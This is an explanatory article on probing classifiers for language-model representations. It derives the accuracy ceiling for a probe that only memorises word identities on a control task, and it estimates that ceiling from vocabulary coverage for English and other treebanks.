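# Accuracy ceilings for probes that memorise words

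## What is a probe, and how could it score well by knowing only the words?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of a word or sentence, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors inside a language model. Since about 2015, researchers have used probes to find out how much grammar a model picks up from text, with the probe's accuracy as their main evidence. But a probe may answer correctly because it has memorised which label goes with which word. Such a probe can only guess on words missing from its training data, so its accuracy has a ceiling that anyone with the data can compute. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) stated this ceiling. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still warns that a probe can score high by memorising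 word identities.

### Words and their vectors

A word token is one occurrence of a word in a text, and a word type is a distinct word form. The sentence "the senators back the bill" has five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. A token's type is also called its word identity. The number of types can depend on choices such as whether to count "A" and "a" as the same word. A sample sentence in *Contextual Word Representations* (Smith, 2019) has thirteen tokens and eleven types, or ten types if "A" and "a" count as the same word.

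Language models work on lists of numbers, called vectors. Word embedding, an older way of turning words into vectors, assigns one fixed vector to each word type. Every token of "back" therefore gets the same vector, whether senators back a bill or a child sits in the back of a car. ELMo, a language model from 2018, also starts from vectors for the word types, but then passes them through a neural network that mixes in information from the surrounding words. BERT and its successors do much the same with another kind of network. A representation is the vector that a language model computes for a word in its sentence.

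The two tokens of "the" now have different representations, because one comes before "senators" and the other before "bill". The representation of "back" can contain some information about the plural noun on its left and the article on its right, which a human reader would use to tell that "back" is a verb here. Each token has one representation at each layer of the network, and researchers often probe the layers separately.

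To train a probe, researchers freeze the language model so that nothing in it changes, run sentences through it, and save the representation of each word with its correct label. They then train the probe on these pairs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the representation, training adjusts the numbers in *A* and *b*, and softmax turns the scores, one per label, into probabilities. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) probe adds one or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* sets negative numbers to zero. The hidden layer lets the probe respond to combinations of the components of *h*, whereas a linear probe can only add up the evidence from each component separately.

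### Part-of-speech tagging

Part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling every word in a text with its part of speech, is the standard test case for probes. In the sentence about the senators, the labels are determiner, plural noun, present-tense verb, determiner and singular noun. A dictionary alone is not enough for this task, because many common words have several parts of speech. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, list six for "back", including the adjective in "a back seat" and the particle in "buy back debt".

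For English, the labelled text often comes from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated texts. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini report that the project ran from 1989 to 1996 and tagged about seven million words, including IBM computer manuals, nursing notes and Wall Street Journal articles. The usual tagset has 45 tags: 36 core tags, with the rest for punctuation and the like. The tags make finer distinctions than school grammar does. Verbs alone have six, so "eat", "ate" and "eaten" get different tags.

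Hewitt and Liang use the Treebank's standard split into training, development and test data. They train their probes on 39,832 sentences and report accuracy as the share of tokens in the development sentences that a probe labels correctly. A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo gets 97.2 per cent right. Jurafsky and Martin put human accuracy on English at about 97 per cent.

### What a high score is supposed to show

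Researchers usually conclude from a figure like 97.2 per cent that the representation encodes parts of speech. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the standard reasoning, which is that a probe's accurate predictions of a property on examples outside its training data suggest that the representations contain information about that property.

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained neural networks to translate, froze the part that processes the source sentence, and trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict tags from the resulting vectors. They used the classifier's accuracy as a stand-in for the quality of the vectors. Vectors from the first layer gave better tagging than either fixed word vectors or vectors from the second layer, although systems with two layers translated better than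 systems with one. From the difference in accuracy between layers, they suggested that lower layers learn the structure of words while higher layers deal more with meaning.

Belinkov (2021) reviewed such experiments in *Probing Classifiers* and found that researchers took good accuracy as a sign of a representation's "quality", or of the "readability" or "extractability" of what it contains, often without defining the term they used.

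Hewitt (2019), in the web article *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, distinguishes two hypotheses that are easily confused. Researchers want to know whether the model has developed a notion of part of speech that helps it do the job it was built for. A probing experiment tests the weaker hypothesis that the representation has features that predict the part of speech, can be extracted by a given family of functions after a given training procedure, generalise to held-out examples, and outperform some baseline representation. A vector that encoded only the identity of its word would pass all of these tests, except possibly the baseline comparison.

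### The word as a shortcut

A linear probe does well even on one-hot vectors, which contain no grammar. A one-hot vector has one position for every word type in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the position for the given word and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying *A* by this vector picks out one column of *A*, so the probe works as a lookup table with one column per word. Training gives each column a high score for the tag its word usually had.

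The table is useful because most word types have only one tag: 86 per cent of those in the Treebank's Wall Street Journal text, by Jurafsky and Martin's count. The remaining types are common words and account for 55 per cent of the tokens, but even for these, one tag often dominates. For example, "a" can be the name of a letter, but it is rarely used that way.

Real representations have far fewer dimensions than there are word types, and they shift with context. A probe can still act as a lookup table if it can tell which word a vector belongs to, and there is good reason to think it often can. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in GPT-style models different inputs almost surely produce different vectors. The representation therefore preserves the words, though the proof doesn't show that a small probe can extract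 them. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested this in 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, by training probes to identify each word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate in the early layers and less accurate in later ones.

That pattern allows another explanation of the translation experiment. The probe may have scored higher on the first layer than on the second because words were easier to identify there, even if the first layer represented grammar no better. Hewitt and Liang raise the same possibility for the two layers of ELMo.

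Hewitt's web article illustrates the danger with a toy language. Its words are *a*, *b* and so on, and linguists have given it three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model turns each word token into one of two symbols, M or N, and the linguists want to know whether it has learned the parts of speech. As an invented example, suppose a text has ten tokens, five tagged Q, three R and two S, and the model produces M for every Q and N for every R and S. A probe that receives only the symbols will learn to answer Q for M. For N it will answer R, because R is more common than S. It gets eight tokens right. Both mistakes fall on S, and they show that the model does not distinguish R from S.

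We would expect a real representation to carry the word as well as the symbol. If every R in the text is the word *a* and every S is the word *b*, the probe receives N-with-*a* and N-with-*b*, and it learns from the training labels to call the first R and the second S. It gets all ten tokens right. The model's symbols still don't distinguish R from S, but the probe no longer makes the mistakes that revealed this. Hewitt calls this the probe confounder problem, in which a probe can pick up several signals, some of them unrelated to the property, and use its labelled examples to memorise arbitrary distinctions based on them.

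The answers are correct, and a word is good evidence for its part of speech. The experimenter's mistake is to credit the model with the distinction between R and S, which came from linguists through the training labels. Hewitt compares the model to a camera. A neural network can learn to label the camera's photographs, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify images.

Something similar may happen in English, with signals other than the whole word. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plural ones, an error their linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the MLP probe detects one sign that a word is plural and another that it is a name, and combines the two itself.

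As a baseline, researchers often train the same probe on vectors from a network with random weights and count only how much better the probe does with the trained model. Hewitt grants that this puts the accuracy in context, but it doesn't directly show how many decisions the probe can make on its own.

### Why new sentences do not help

Probing studies routinely test probes on sentences that were not used in training, which is the standard guard against memorisation in machine learning. This works against a probe that memorises whole sentences, but it does little against one that memorises individual words, because most words in the test sentences also appeared in training.

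Suppose the training data contain "the senators back the bill" and the evaluation data contain "the bill divided the senators". The second sentence is new, and nearly all its representations are new too, because the words have different neighbours. But four of its five tokens belong to word types that appeared in the training sentence. If the probe can recognise "bill" from its new vector, it can output the label it stored for that word in training, which will be correct. The probe has no stored label for "divided", the only new word.

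Real corpora repeat words much more than this pair of sentences does. By Jurafsky and Martin's figures, the Wall Street Journal text has about 1.29 million tokens but only about 51,000 types, so the average type occurs about 25 times. Many words are much rarer than that, and a stored label will also be wrong whenever a word like "back" appears in an unusual role. Still, most words in a held-out sentence will have appeared in the probe's training data.

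Held-out accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a representation marks parts of speech or only marks words, leaving the probe to learn each word's part of speech. Researchers who use probes still have to check for this. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) repeated their probing of Llama 3 8B with a random tag for each word type. Hewitt and Liang introduced this method, called a control task, for this purpose. Interpreting the result requires a baseline. One baseline is the highest accuracy that a memorising probe could reach if it stored one label per word type, used no other information, and guessed when a word was new.

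## Where does the accuracy ceiling come from?

A control task gives every word type a random label, so a probe can do well on it only by remembering words. Hewitt and Liang define such a task by two properties, structure and randomness. Structure means that a token's label depends only on its word type, so "ran" has the same label in every sentence. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn at random, independently of the labels for all other types.

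The construction takes two steps, which *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes for part-of-speech tags. The experimenter first draws a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, then gives every token in the corpus the tag drawn for its word. In Hewitt and Liang's notation, *C*(*v*) is the label drawn for type *v*, and a sentence *x*₁, …, *x*_T gets the labels *C*(*x*₁), …, *C*(*x*_T). The sentences, their representations and the set of possible labels are the same as in the linguistic task.

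Hewitt and Liang illustrate this with two sentences and the 45 Treebank tags, numbered 1 to 45. "The cat ran quickly ." gets the labels 10, 37, 10, 15 and 3. "The dog ran after !" gets 10, 15, 10, 42 and 42. "The" and "ran" each keep the same label in both sentences. They share the label 10 by chance, as do "after" and the exclamation mark with 42.

Suppose an experimenter trains a probe on the first sentence and tests it on the second. The probe can learn the labels of "The" and "ran", but it cannot infer the other three, however much grammar the representations contain. As Hewitt points out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, no representation can have learned the task beforehand, because the labels are random.

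Hewitt and Liang state that performance can be no higher than the share of evaluation tokens whose types occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the other tokens. They don't prove this, but the proof is short.

### The proof

Seen types are those that occur in the training data. The training data contain *C*(*v*) for each seen type *v*, and structure guarantees that the label is the same in evaluation. A probe that has stored this label will get every token of that type right. Tokens of seen types make up a share *c* of the evaluation data, called the coverage, so they contribute at most *c* to the accuracy. In the two-sentence example, *c* is 2/5.

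Now take a token whose type *v* is not in the training data. The probe's answer can depend on the representations, on the training labels, and on any random numbers used in training the probe. The draw of *C*(*v*) is independent of all of these. If the probe answers *k* with probability *a*_k, and the draw gives label *k* with probability *p*_k, the answer is right with probability

Σ_k *a*_k *p*_k ≤ max_k *p*_k = *q*.

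The sum is a weighted average of the label probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. This largest probability is the chance rate *q*. Unseen tokens are a share 1 − *c* of the evaluation data, so

expected accuracy ≤ *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

The right-hand side is the accuracy ceiling. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the probe or on whether it uses context, so an MLP probe with a million hidden units has the same ceiling as a linear probe. A memorising probe that gives every new word the most likely label reaches this ceiling exactly.

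Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, arrive at the same quantity by counting errors. They describe a "probe" with no learned parameters, which is a lookup table. If a word occurs in the training set, the table returns the label it had there. Otherwise it returns the most frequent training label. The table is wrong only when the word is new (probability 1 − *c*) and the guess is wrong (probability 1 − *q*), so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*), which equals *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*. They conclude that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which is one of their objections to using such tasks at all.

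For part-of-speech tagging in English, reasonable values are *c* = 0.97 and *q* = 0.13. This value of *q* is roughly the share of the most common tag in a sample of the Treebank, according to a table of tag counts published by Packt. The ceiling is then 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.13 = 0.9739, or 97.4 per cent, and guessing contributes only 0.4 of a percentage point. Guessing matters much more when coverage is lower and there are fewer labels. If *c* = 0.80 and there are two equally likely labels, the ceiling is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90, or 90 per cent, and guessing contributes ten percentage points.

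### What "chance" means

Chance accuracy has at least three meanings, which give different numbers. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Guessing each label equally often gives an accuracy of 1/3, whatever the probabilities are. Guessing labels in proportion to their probabilities gives 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Always guessing the most likely label gives 0.5, and no other strategy does better. A ceiling has to allow for the best strategy, so *q* = 0.5 here.

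With 45 tags in roughly Treebank proportions, guessing uniformly at random is right 2.2 per cent of the time, and always guessing the most common tag is right 13 per cent of the time. Mistakenly using the uniform rate lowers the calculated ceiling only from 97.4 to 97.1 per cent when coverage *c* is 0.97, but from 82.6 to 80.4 per cent when *c* is 0.80.

The value of *q* also depends on how the experimenter draws the labels. Hewitt and Liang draw them in proportion to the real tags' frequencies among tokens, but say the exact distribution isn't crucial. NeuroX, a software library with code for control tasks, lets users choose between this distribution and a uniform one. With the uniform distribution, every guess is equally likely to be right, so *q* is 1 divided by the number of labels.

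An experimenter who drew the labels knows which one is most likely. The probe has to infer this from the training data, and the obvious method, counting how many training tokens have each label, can pick the wrong one. Suppose that labels A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a training text has 100 tokens. "The" accounts for 30 of them, and the other 70 are different words that occur once each. If "the" is assigned C, that label gets those 30 tokens and about 14 more from the other words, while A gets only about 35. A lookup table that counts tokens will therefore predict C for every new word and be right 20 per cent of the time, whereas predicting A would be right 50 per cent of the time. Counting each distinct word once would avoid the mistake, because "the" would then count no more than any other word.

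The same imbalance affects the error rate in the closed form. Pimentel and colleagues measure it over all the tags in the test set, where "the" makes C look like a good guess. Suppose the test text has the same proportions as the training text and *c* = 0.9. C is the label of about 44 per cent of the tokens, so the closed form gives the table an accuracy of 1 − 0.1 × 0.56, or 94.4 per cent. The table's expected accuracy is really 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92 per cent, and the ceiling is 95 per cent. The closed form gives the ceiling only if it uses the error rate of the best guess on unseen tokens alone.

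### What the formula assumes

The formula rests on four premises, and it fails differently without each of them.

The formula *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* assumes that each type has only one label, which is not true of real part-of-speech tags. Suppose "back" occurs ten times in the evaluation data, six times as an adverb, three times as a noun and once as a verb. A probe that has memorised "adverb" for "back" gets six right, while a probe that uses the context can get all ten. Memorised labels therefore contribute less than *c* to accuracy, and the formula does not give a memorising probe's score on these tags. Types can also be word pairs or triples. For probes that predict statistics of pairs and triples, Wang and colleagues give each pair or triple its own random value. Coverage must then count pairs or triples, and it will usually be lower than for single words.

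The labels of different word types must be independent. Real part-of-speech tags are not, because words that look alike often have the same tag. Brants (2000) found that 98 per cent of the words ending in *-able* in the Treebank's Wall Street Journal text are adjectives. The TnT tagger uses a word's last letters and the tags around it to guess the tags of words that never occurred in its training data. It tagged 85.5 per cent of such tokens in the Treebank correctly. In a control task, "fashionable" and "variable" have unrelated labels, so their shared ending doesn't help predict them.

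An experimenter can also make the labels dependent on each other by accident. For example, an experimenter might shuffle the labels A, A, B and B and assign them to four word types. If the three types in the training data have the labels A, A and B, the fourth must be B. The effect is tiny with thousands of types, but drawing each label separately avoids it.

A probe can reach the ceiling only if it can tell which word a representation belongs to. If it can't, the ceiling is still an upper bound, because losing information never helps a probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the word is always recoverable in principle. They assume that no two tokens in different contexts have exactly the same vector, which implies that some function maps every vector to its word type. They add that this function may be hard to learn from limited data.

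Later work supports both points. Nikolaou and colleagues list the exceptions to their proof that different inputs get different vectors. One is a model that assigns exactly the same starting vector to two vocabulary items, which won't happen by chance in ordinary training. Another is quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory. Their method for recovering a text tries vocabulary items at each position, given the words already recovered, until one reproduces the observed vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the answer as unique but hard to compute efficiently. A probe's task is harder because it applies one fixed function to one vector and cannot run the language model to test its guesses.

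In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how well BERT's representations preserve the identity of the input word. They trained a function to map each representation back to its input vector, then looked for the nearest match among the words of the same passage. Most tokens could be identified this way, though fewer in later layers. A control task is harder because the probe must distinguish a word from every other word type in the training data, not just from those in the same passage.

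How well a probe can memorise words depends on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), replacing the trained model with one that had random weights substantially reduced accuracy on a part-of-speech control task under all three probing methods.

Converting text to lower case can also hide a word's identity. Brunner and colleagues used a version of BERT that does this, so "The" and "the" become the same input. If a control task gives them different labels, a probe on this model can tell them apart only by clues such as their position in the sentence. The NeuroX code has a setting that ignores capitals and gives both forms the same label. This also increases coverage, because a word that occurs only in lower case in training now counts as seen when it opens a test sentence.

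Finally, the score must be a share of tokens. Suppose an evaluation text has 97 seen tokens of 40 types and three unseen tokens of three other types. Coverage is 97 per cent by tokens but 93 per cent by types (40 of 43). If the experimenter scores each type once, the ceiling for *q* = 0.13 falls from 97.4 to 93.9 per cent.

Other scores do not fit the formula at all. Bondielli and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no probe for each tag and report its F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of the tag's tokens that it finds. Because each tag has its own score, a rare tag counts as much as a common one. If most of the tokens with a rare tag are unseen, a memorising probe will score very badly on that tag even when it labels 97 per cent of all tokens correctly.

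### How far a single result can stray

The ceiling applies to accuracy averaged over many random draws of the labels. On a single draw, a probe can exceed it through lucky guesses.

Consider a memorising probe that gives every unseen word the same, likeliest label. For each unseen type *v*, the guess is right with probability *q*, and it is then right for all *n*_v of that type's tokens at once. With *N* evaluation tokens in total, the variance of the accuracy is

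*q*(1 − *q*) Σ (*n*_v/*N*)²,

where the sum runs over the unseen types. The seen tokens add nothing, because the probe gets them right in every draw.

Because of the squares, luck matters more when a few types supply most of the unseen tokens. If 30 of 1,000 evaluation tokens are unseen and *q* = 0.13, the expected accuracy is 97.4 per cent however the 30 tokens are divided into types. If they belong to 30 types, the probe gets about four of them right, and the standard deviation of its accuracy is 0.18 of a percentage point. If all 30 are tokens of one type, perhaps the name of a company in the news, the standard deviation is 1.0 point, and the accuracy is 97 per cent in 87 draws out of 100 and 100 per cent in the other 13.

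A score slightly above the ceiling therefore does not prove that the data or the formula is wrong. The experimenter can check for an error by drawing new labels several times, retraining the probe each time and averaging the scores. Reporting only the highest score would not be a valid check, because the ceiling does not apply to the best of several draws.

### Labels drawn for each example

Some experimenters give every example its own random label and call this a "control task" or cite Hewitt and Liang for it, but it is a different procedure. Two tokens of "ran" would then usually have different labels. Remembering one token's label doesn't help predict the other's, so the ceiling is *q* whatever the coverage.

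*From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image-generating models, shuffles the labels among examples and calls this a control task, following Hewitt and Liang. It says accuracy on held-out examples should stay at chance because arbitrary labels do not generalise. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-valued property averaged 33.2 per cent accuracy after such a shuffle. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes for a two-answer task scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent.

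These checks are useful for confirming that no information about the evaluation labels has leaked into training, but they do not measure memorisation, because a probe would score *q* whether it had unlimited memory or none. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their method from earlier experiments that gave every example its own random label and showed that neural networks can fit pure noise in their training data. Accuracy on new examples does not reveal that ability.

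How the control labels are drawn matters most for selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on part-of-speech tags would have a selectivity of about 84 points against labels drawn per example, even if it had only memorised words. A perfect memoriser with the same score would have a selectivity of about zero if the labels were drawn per word type, so selectivity figures from the two kinds of control task should not be compared.

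*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both controls with probes trained on internal states from successive positions in a model's written-out reasoning. States at some positions are more likely to have the property of interest, so a probe might score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang do for a word type. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the proportion of states labelled as having the property but breaks the link between each state and its label. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases reported for the main layers, so they had learned something besides the position. The ceiling formula does not apply to these scores because they measure how well a probe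 ranks the states, not how many labels it gets right.

### When the label is a position in the sentence

Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for dependency edge prediction, in which a probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In their example sentence, which begins "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing", the word "The" depends on "Committee", so the correct answer in the real task is position 5. The control task assigns each word type one of three rules with equal probability. Under these rules, a token attaches to itself, to the first token of the sentence, or to the last. The task uses rules rather than random positions because a position such as 12 doesn't exist in a sentence of eight words.

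For an unseen word in the middle of a sentence, the three rules give three different answers, so guessing any one of them is right a third of the time. For the first word, "attach to self" and "attach to first" both give position 1, so guessing 1 is right two thirds of the time. Guessing the last position for the last word is also right two thirds of the time. If a share *e* of the unseen tokens are the first or last word in sentences of at least two words, the chance rate is (1 + *e*)/3, or about 37 per cent when *e* = 0.1.

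The overlap also makes the labels of some seen words ambiguous. In the control version of the example sentence, "The" attaches to position 1, which fits both the "self" rule and the "first" rule. The later word "the" attaches to the last token, so the two forms are evidently separate types, and the rule for "The" can't be inferred from the lower-case form. If a type occurs in training only as the first word of a sentence and attaches to position 1 there, either rule could apply when it appears in the middle of an evaluation sentence, and the best guess is right half the time. The formula treats the correct label for such a token as certain, so it sets the ceiling slightly too high for this task.

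## How high is the ceiling for a given corpus?

An experimenter can calculate the ceiling *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* before training any probe. The chance rate *q* depends on how the control labels are drawn. The experimenter finds the coverage *c* by counting words in the training and evaluation files. Coverage depends on the amount of training data, the language, how similar the two texts are, and the rule for deciding when two tokens are the same word.

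The whole calculation is short:

```
train_types = set of all words in the training file

seen = 0
total = 0
for each scored word in the evaluation file:
    total = total + 1
    if the word is in train_types:
        seen = seen + 1
c = seen / total

if the control labels follow the real tag frequencies:
    q = (tokens with the commonest tag) / (all tokens)
if the control labels are uniform:
    q = 1 / (number of labels)

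ceiling = c + (1 - c) * q
```

The coverage calculation should include only tokens that count towards the probe's score. Wang and colleagues, for example, leave punctuation out of both training and evaluation in their syntactic tasks. Commas and full stops occur in any training text, so leaving them out lowers coverage. If 1,000 evaluation tokens include 120 punctuation marks and 30 unseen words, coverage is 97.0 per cent with the punctuation and 96.6 per cent without it.

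### Why coverage is high but never complete

A page or two of training text is enough to cover about half the tokens in new text. Brants trained the TnT tagger on samples of the Treebank's Wall Street Journal text and measured the share of tokens in separate test samples that had not appeared in training. After 1,000 training tokens, or about 40 sentences, 50.3 per cent of the test tokens were unseen. The share fell to 26.8 per cent after 10,000 tokens, 9.8 per cent after 100,000 and 2.9 per cent after a million.

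The first thousand tokens make such a difference because a few word types, such as "the", "of" and the comma, account for a large share of all tokens and appear in almost any sample. A calculation in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) shows that the risk of missing a word falls quickly as the word becomes more common. If an experimenter randomly splits the sentences of a text into two halves, a word that occurs in *n* sentences will be absent from the first half with a probability of about (1/2)ⁿ. That is one half for a word found in one sentence, but about one in a thousand for a word found in ten.

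Unseen tokens are mostly rare words. Hewitt and Liang illustrate their probes' errors with Wall Street Journal phrases that contain "Kan.-based", "Dataproducts" and "7.8". A larger training text would include more such names, compounds and figures, but later issues of the newspaper would still contain new ones.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the unseen share from the training text alone:

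1 − *c* ≈ *N*₁/*N*,

where *N* is the number of training tokens and *N*₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. To see why it works, imagine removing one token at random from the training text. The remaining text lacks that token's type only if the type occurred once, and the chance of picking such a token is *N*₁/*N*. If the evaluation text comes from the same source, its tokens should be new about as often. As an invented example, suppose 25,000 types occur once in a training text of 1,000,000 tokens. The estimated unseen share is 2.5 per cent, so coverage is 97.5 per cent, and with *q* = 0.13 the ceiling is 97.8 per cent.

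The estimate is too low when the evaluation text covers different subjects from the training text. Suppose one newspaper article mentions a company eight times and no other article mentions it. If the article is in the training text, the name adds nothing to *N*₁ because it occurs more than once. If the article is in the evaluation text instead, all eight tokens are unseen. Brants tests on unbroken stretches of text because testing on every tenth sentence would leave other parts of the same articles in the training data, which significantly reduces the share of unknown words.

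The error grows when the training and evaluation text come from different domains. A probe trained on the Treebank's newspaper articles and evaluated on its nursing notes would be tested on many medical terms that are common in the notes but absent from the articles. Counting the words that occur only once in the articles cannot show how many such terms there are. Counting the unseen tokens directly is safer once the evaluation file exists.

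### Ceilings for English and other languages

In published studies of the Penn Treebank, about 3 per cent of test words do not appear in the training data. Brants's 2.9 per cent is an average over ten divisions of the Wall Street Journal text into 90 per cent training data and 10 per cent test data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *A Robust Transformation-Based Learning Approach*, trained a tagger on 912,344 words from the first 19 sections of the same text and tested it on the last three. Of the 129,654 test words, 3,649 (2.81 per cent) were new. Adams, Millar and colleagues (2013), in *Ending-based Strategies for Part-of-speech Tagging*, estimate from experience with taggers that roughly 4 per cent of words are new even with a million words of training text.

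With *q* = 0.13, these three rates give ceilings of 97.5, 97.6 and 96.5 per cent. Hewitt and Liang divide the Treebank slightly differently but use a similar amount of training text, so their ceiling should be close to the first two.

Other languages can have much lower ceilings. In the table below, the rates for English and for NEGRA, a collection of German newspaper text, come from Brants, and the rest come from Nguyen and colleagues. The share of the most common tag depends on the tagset, so the table gives the ceiling for a low and a high value of *q*.

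| Corpus | Tokens in corpus | Unseen tokens | Ceiling if *q* = 0.1 | Ceiling if *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese (VLSP) | 632,000 | 2.1% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| English (Penn Treebank) | 1,200,000 | 2.9% | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| Czech (PDT) | 1,957,000 | 6.1% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| German (TIGER) | 888,000 | 7.7% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Bulgarian (BulTreeBank) | 322,000 | 10.1% | 90.9% | 93.0% |
| Italian (ISDT) | 190,000 | 11.6% | 89.6% | 91.9% |
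| German (NEGRA) | 355,000 | 11.9% | 89.3% | 91.7% |

Varying *q* over a wide range changes these ceilings by less than three points, so coverage accounts for most of the difference between corpora. The lower value of *q* is probably more accurate for Czech and Bulgarian, because their tags combine part of speech with features such as case and number. Czech has 1,570 different tags, so even the most common one is likely to have a small share.

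Size explains some of the variation in coverage. TIGER and NEGRA are both German, but TIGER is two and a half times as large and has a lower unseen rate. But the Czech corpus, the largest in the table, has twice the unseen rate of the English one. Czech nouns, adjectives and verbs have many inflected forms, and each form is a separate word type. Vietnamese words do not inflect, and the Vietnamese corpus has the lowest unseen rate, with about half as much text as the English one. At an equal size of 200,000 training tokens, 7.0 per cent of the English test tokens in Brants's samples were unseen, against 14.3 per cent of the German ones.

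This makes it risky to compare selectivity between languages. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained linear probes on a multilingual version of BERT with 800 sentences in each of seven languages. Selectivity was lowest for Afrikaans, the only one of the seven with little inflection. They suggest that probes may find it easier to memorise words in such languages. Higher coverage would also lower selectivity, even if the probes memorised equally well in every language, because a language with fewer forms per word leaves fewer unseen tokens. Using the same number of sentences for each language does little to correct this, since the samples contained 21,160 tokens in Afrikaans and only 8,244 in Turkish. The formula gives no exact ceiling here, because the probes predict several features at once and are scored by F1.

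Very small treebanks have even lower ceilings. Pimentel and colleagues probe eleven languages, including Marathi, for which they have 2,997 training tokens. In English, Brants found that 42.8 per cent of test tokens were unseen after 2,000 training tokens and 33.4 per cent after 5,000. With *q* = 0.13, the ceilings would be 63 and 71 per cent. Marathi has more inflection than English, so its ceiling may well be lower than that of an English sample of the same size.

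Coverage can also differ between parts of a single corpus. Nguyen and colleagues divided a Hindi treebank into ten consecutive parts and tested on each in turn. Nine parts had no unknown words, while 3.8 per cent of the words in the tenth were unknown. An average rate from the literature would have been wrong for all ten parts.

### What counts as a word type

Coverage must be measured in the same unit to which the experimenter assigned the control labels. If "walks" and "walked" have separate random labels, having seen one does not help a probe label the other, so they count as two types. If the experimenter assigns labels to lemmas, or dictionary forms, both words get the label of "walk", and a probe that recognises the lemma can label "walking" correctly without having seen that form. Counting lemmas therefore gives higher coverage, but using that figure when each word form has its own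 label would set the ceiling too high.

Capitalisation also affects the ceiling. Hewitt and Liang use the Treebank without preprocessing, so "The" and "the" are two types. Lower-casing would raise coverage but also merge the company Apple with the fruit. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, instead use truecasing, which tries to remove capitals that only mark the start of a sentence and leave names unchanged.

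Zhang and Bowman also limit the vocabulary to the 50,000 most frequent words in their language models' training text and replace every other word with a single placeholder. This can raise coverage a good deal, because the placeholder counts as one type and almost certainly occurs in the probe's training data. If 30 of 1,000 evaluation tokens are unseen and 20 of these are outside the vocabulary, replacing those 20 raises coverage from 97 to 99 per cent. A control task on this text would give all the replaced words the same label.

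In some languages, researchers must also choose what counts as a word. Hebrew attaches the article to the noun, so "the book" is written as one word, but the treebank that Shapiro and colleagues use annotates the two parts separately. They keep the written word whole, to match BERT's training text, and combine the labels of its parts. This lowers coverage, because if "book" occurs in the probe's training data only without the article, the written word for "the book" is unseen even though both parts are familiar.

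Most current language models split text into subwords, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones, taken from a fixed list. The multilingual BERT that Shapiro and colleagues probe has about 100,000 of them. If an experimenter gives each subword its own control label, nearly all the types will occur given enough training text, so *c* approaches 1 and the ceiling approaches 100 per cent. A low control score must then come from the probe's failure to recognise the subwords or store their labels, not from unseen types.

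A fixed list of subwords does not guarantee high coverage of longer units, such as the pairs and triples that Wang and colleagues assign control values to. A list of 50,000 subwords can form 2.5 billion different pairs, far more than any probe's training data could contain.

Experimenters can assign control labels to whole words even when the model uses subwords. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* does this, and gives the probe only the representation of each word's first subword. Coverage must then be measured over whole words, as in the Treebank. But words that begin with the same subword may be hard for the probe to tell apart, particularly in early layers, where the first subword's representation contains little information about the subwords that follow. Control accuracy could then be well below the ceiling even when coverage is high.

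### What happens when the training set shrinks

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to make probes more selective, including training them on less data. They cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400, expecting probes to need fewer examples to learn general rules than to memorise words. For part-of-speech tagging, selectivity rose with little loss of linguistic accuracy, which they took to suggest that the linguistic task requires fewer samples than the control task.

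The idea came from Zhang and Bowman, who had trained probes on all of the Treebank's training sentences, 10 per cent of them, and 1 per cent. With the full set, probes on a network with random weights reached about 94 per cent accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, only three points behind the best trained model. Cutting the data to 1 per cent lowered accuracy by about two points for the best trained model and by 19 points for the random network.

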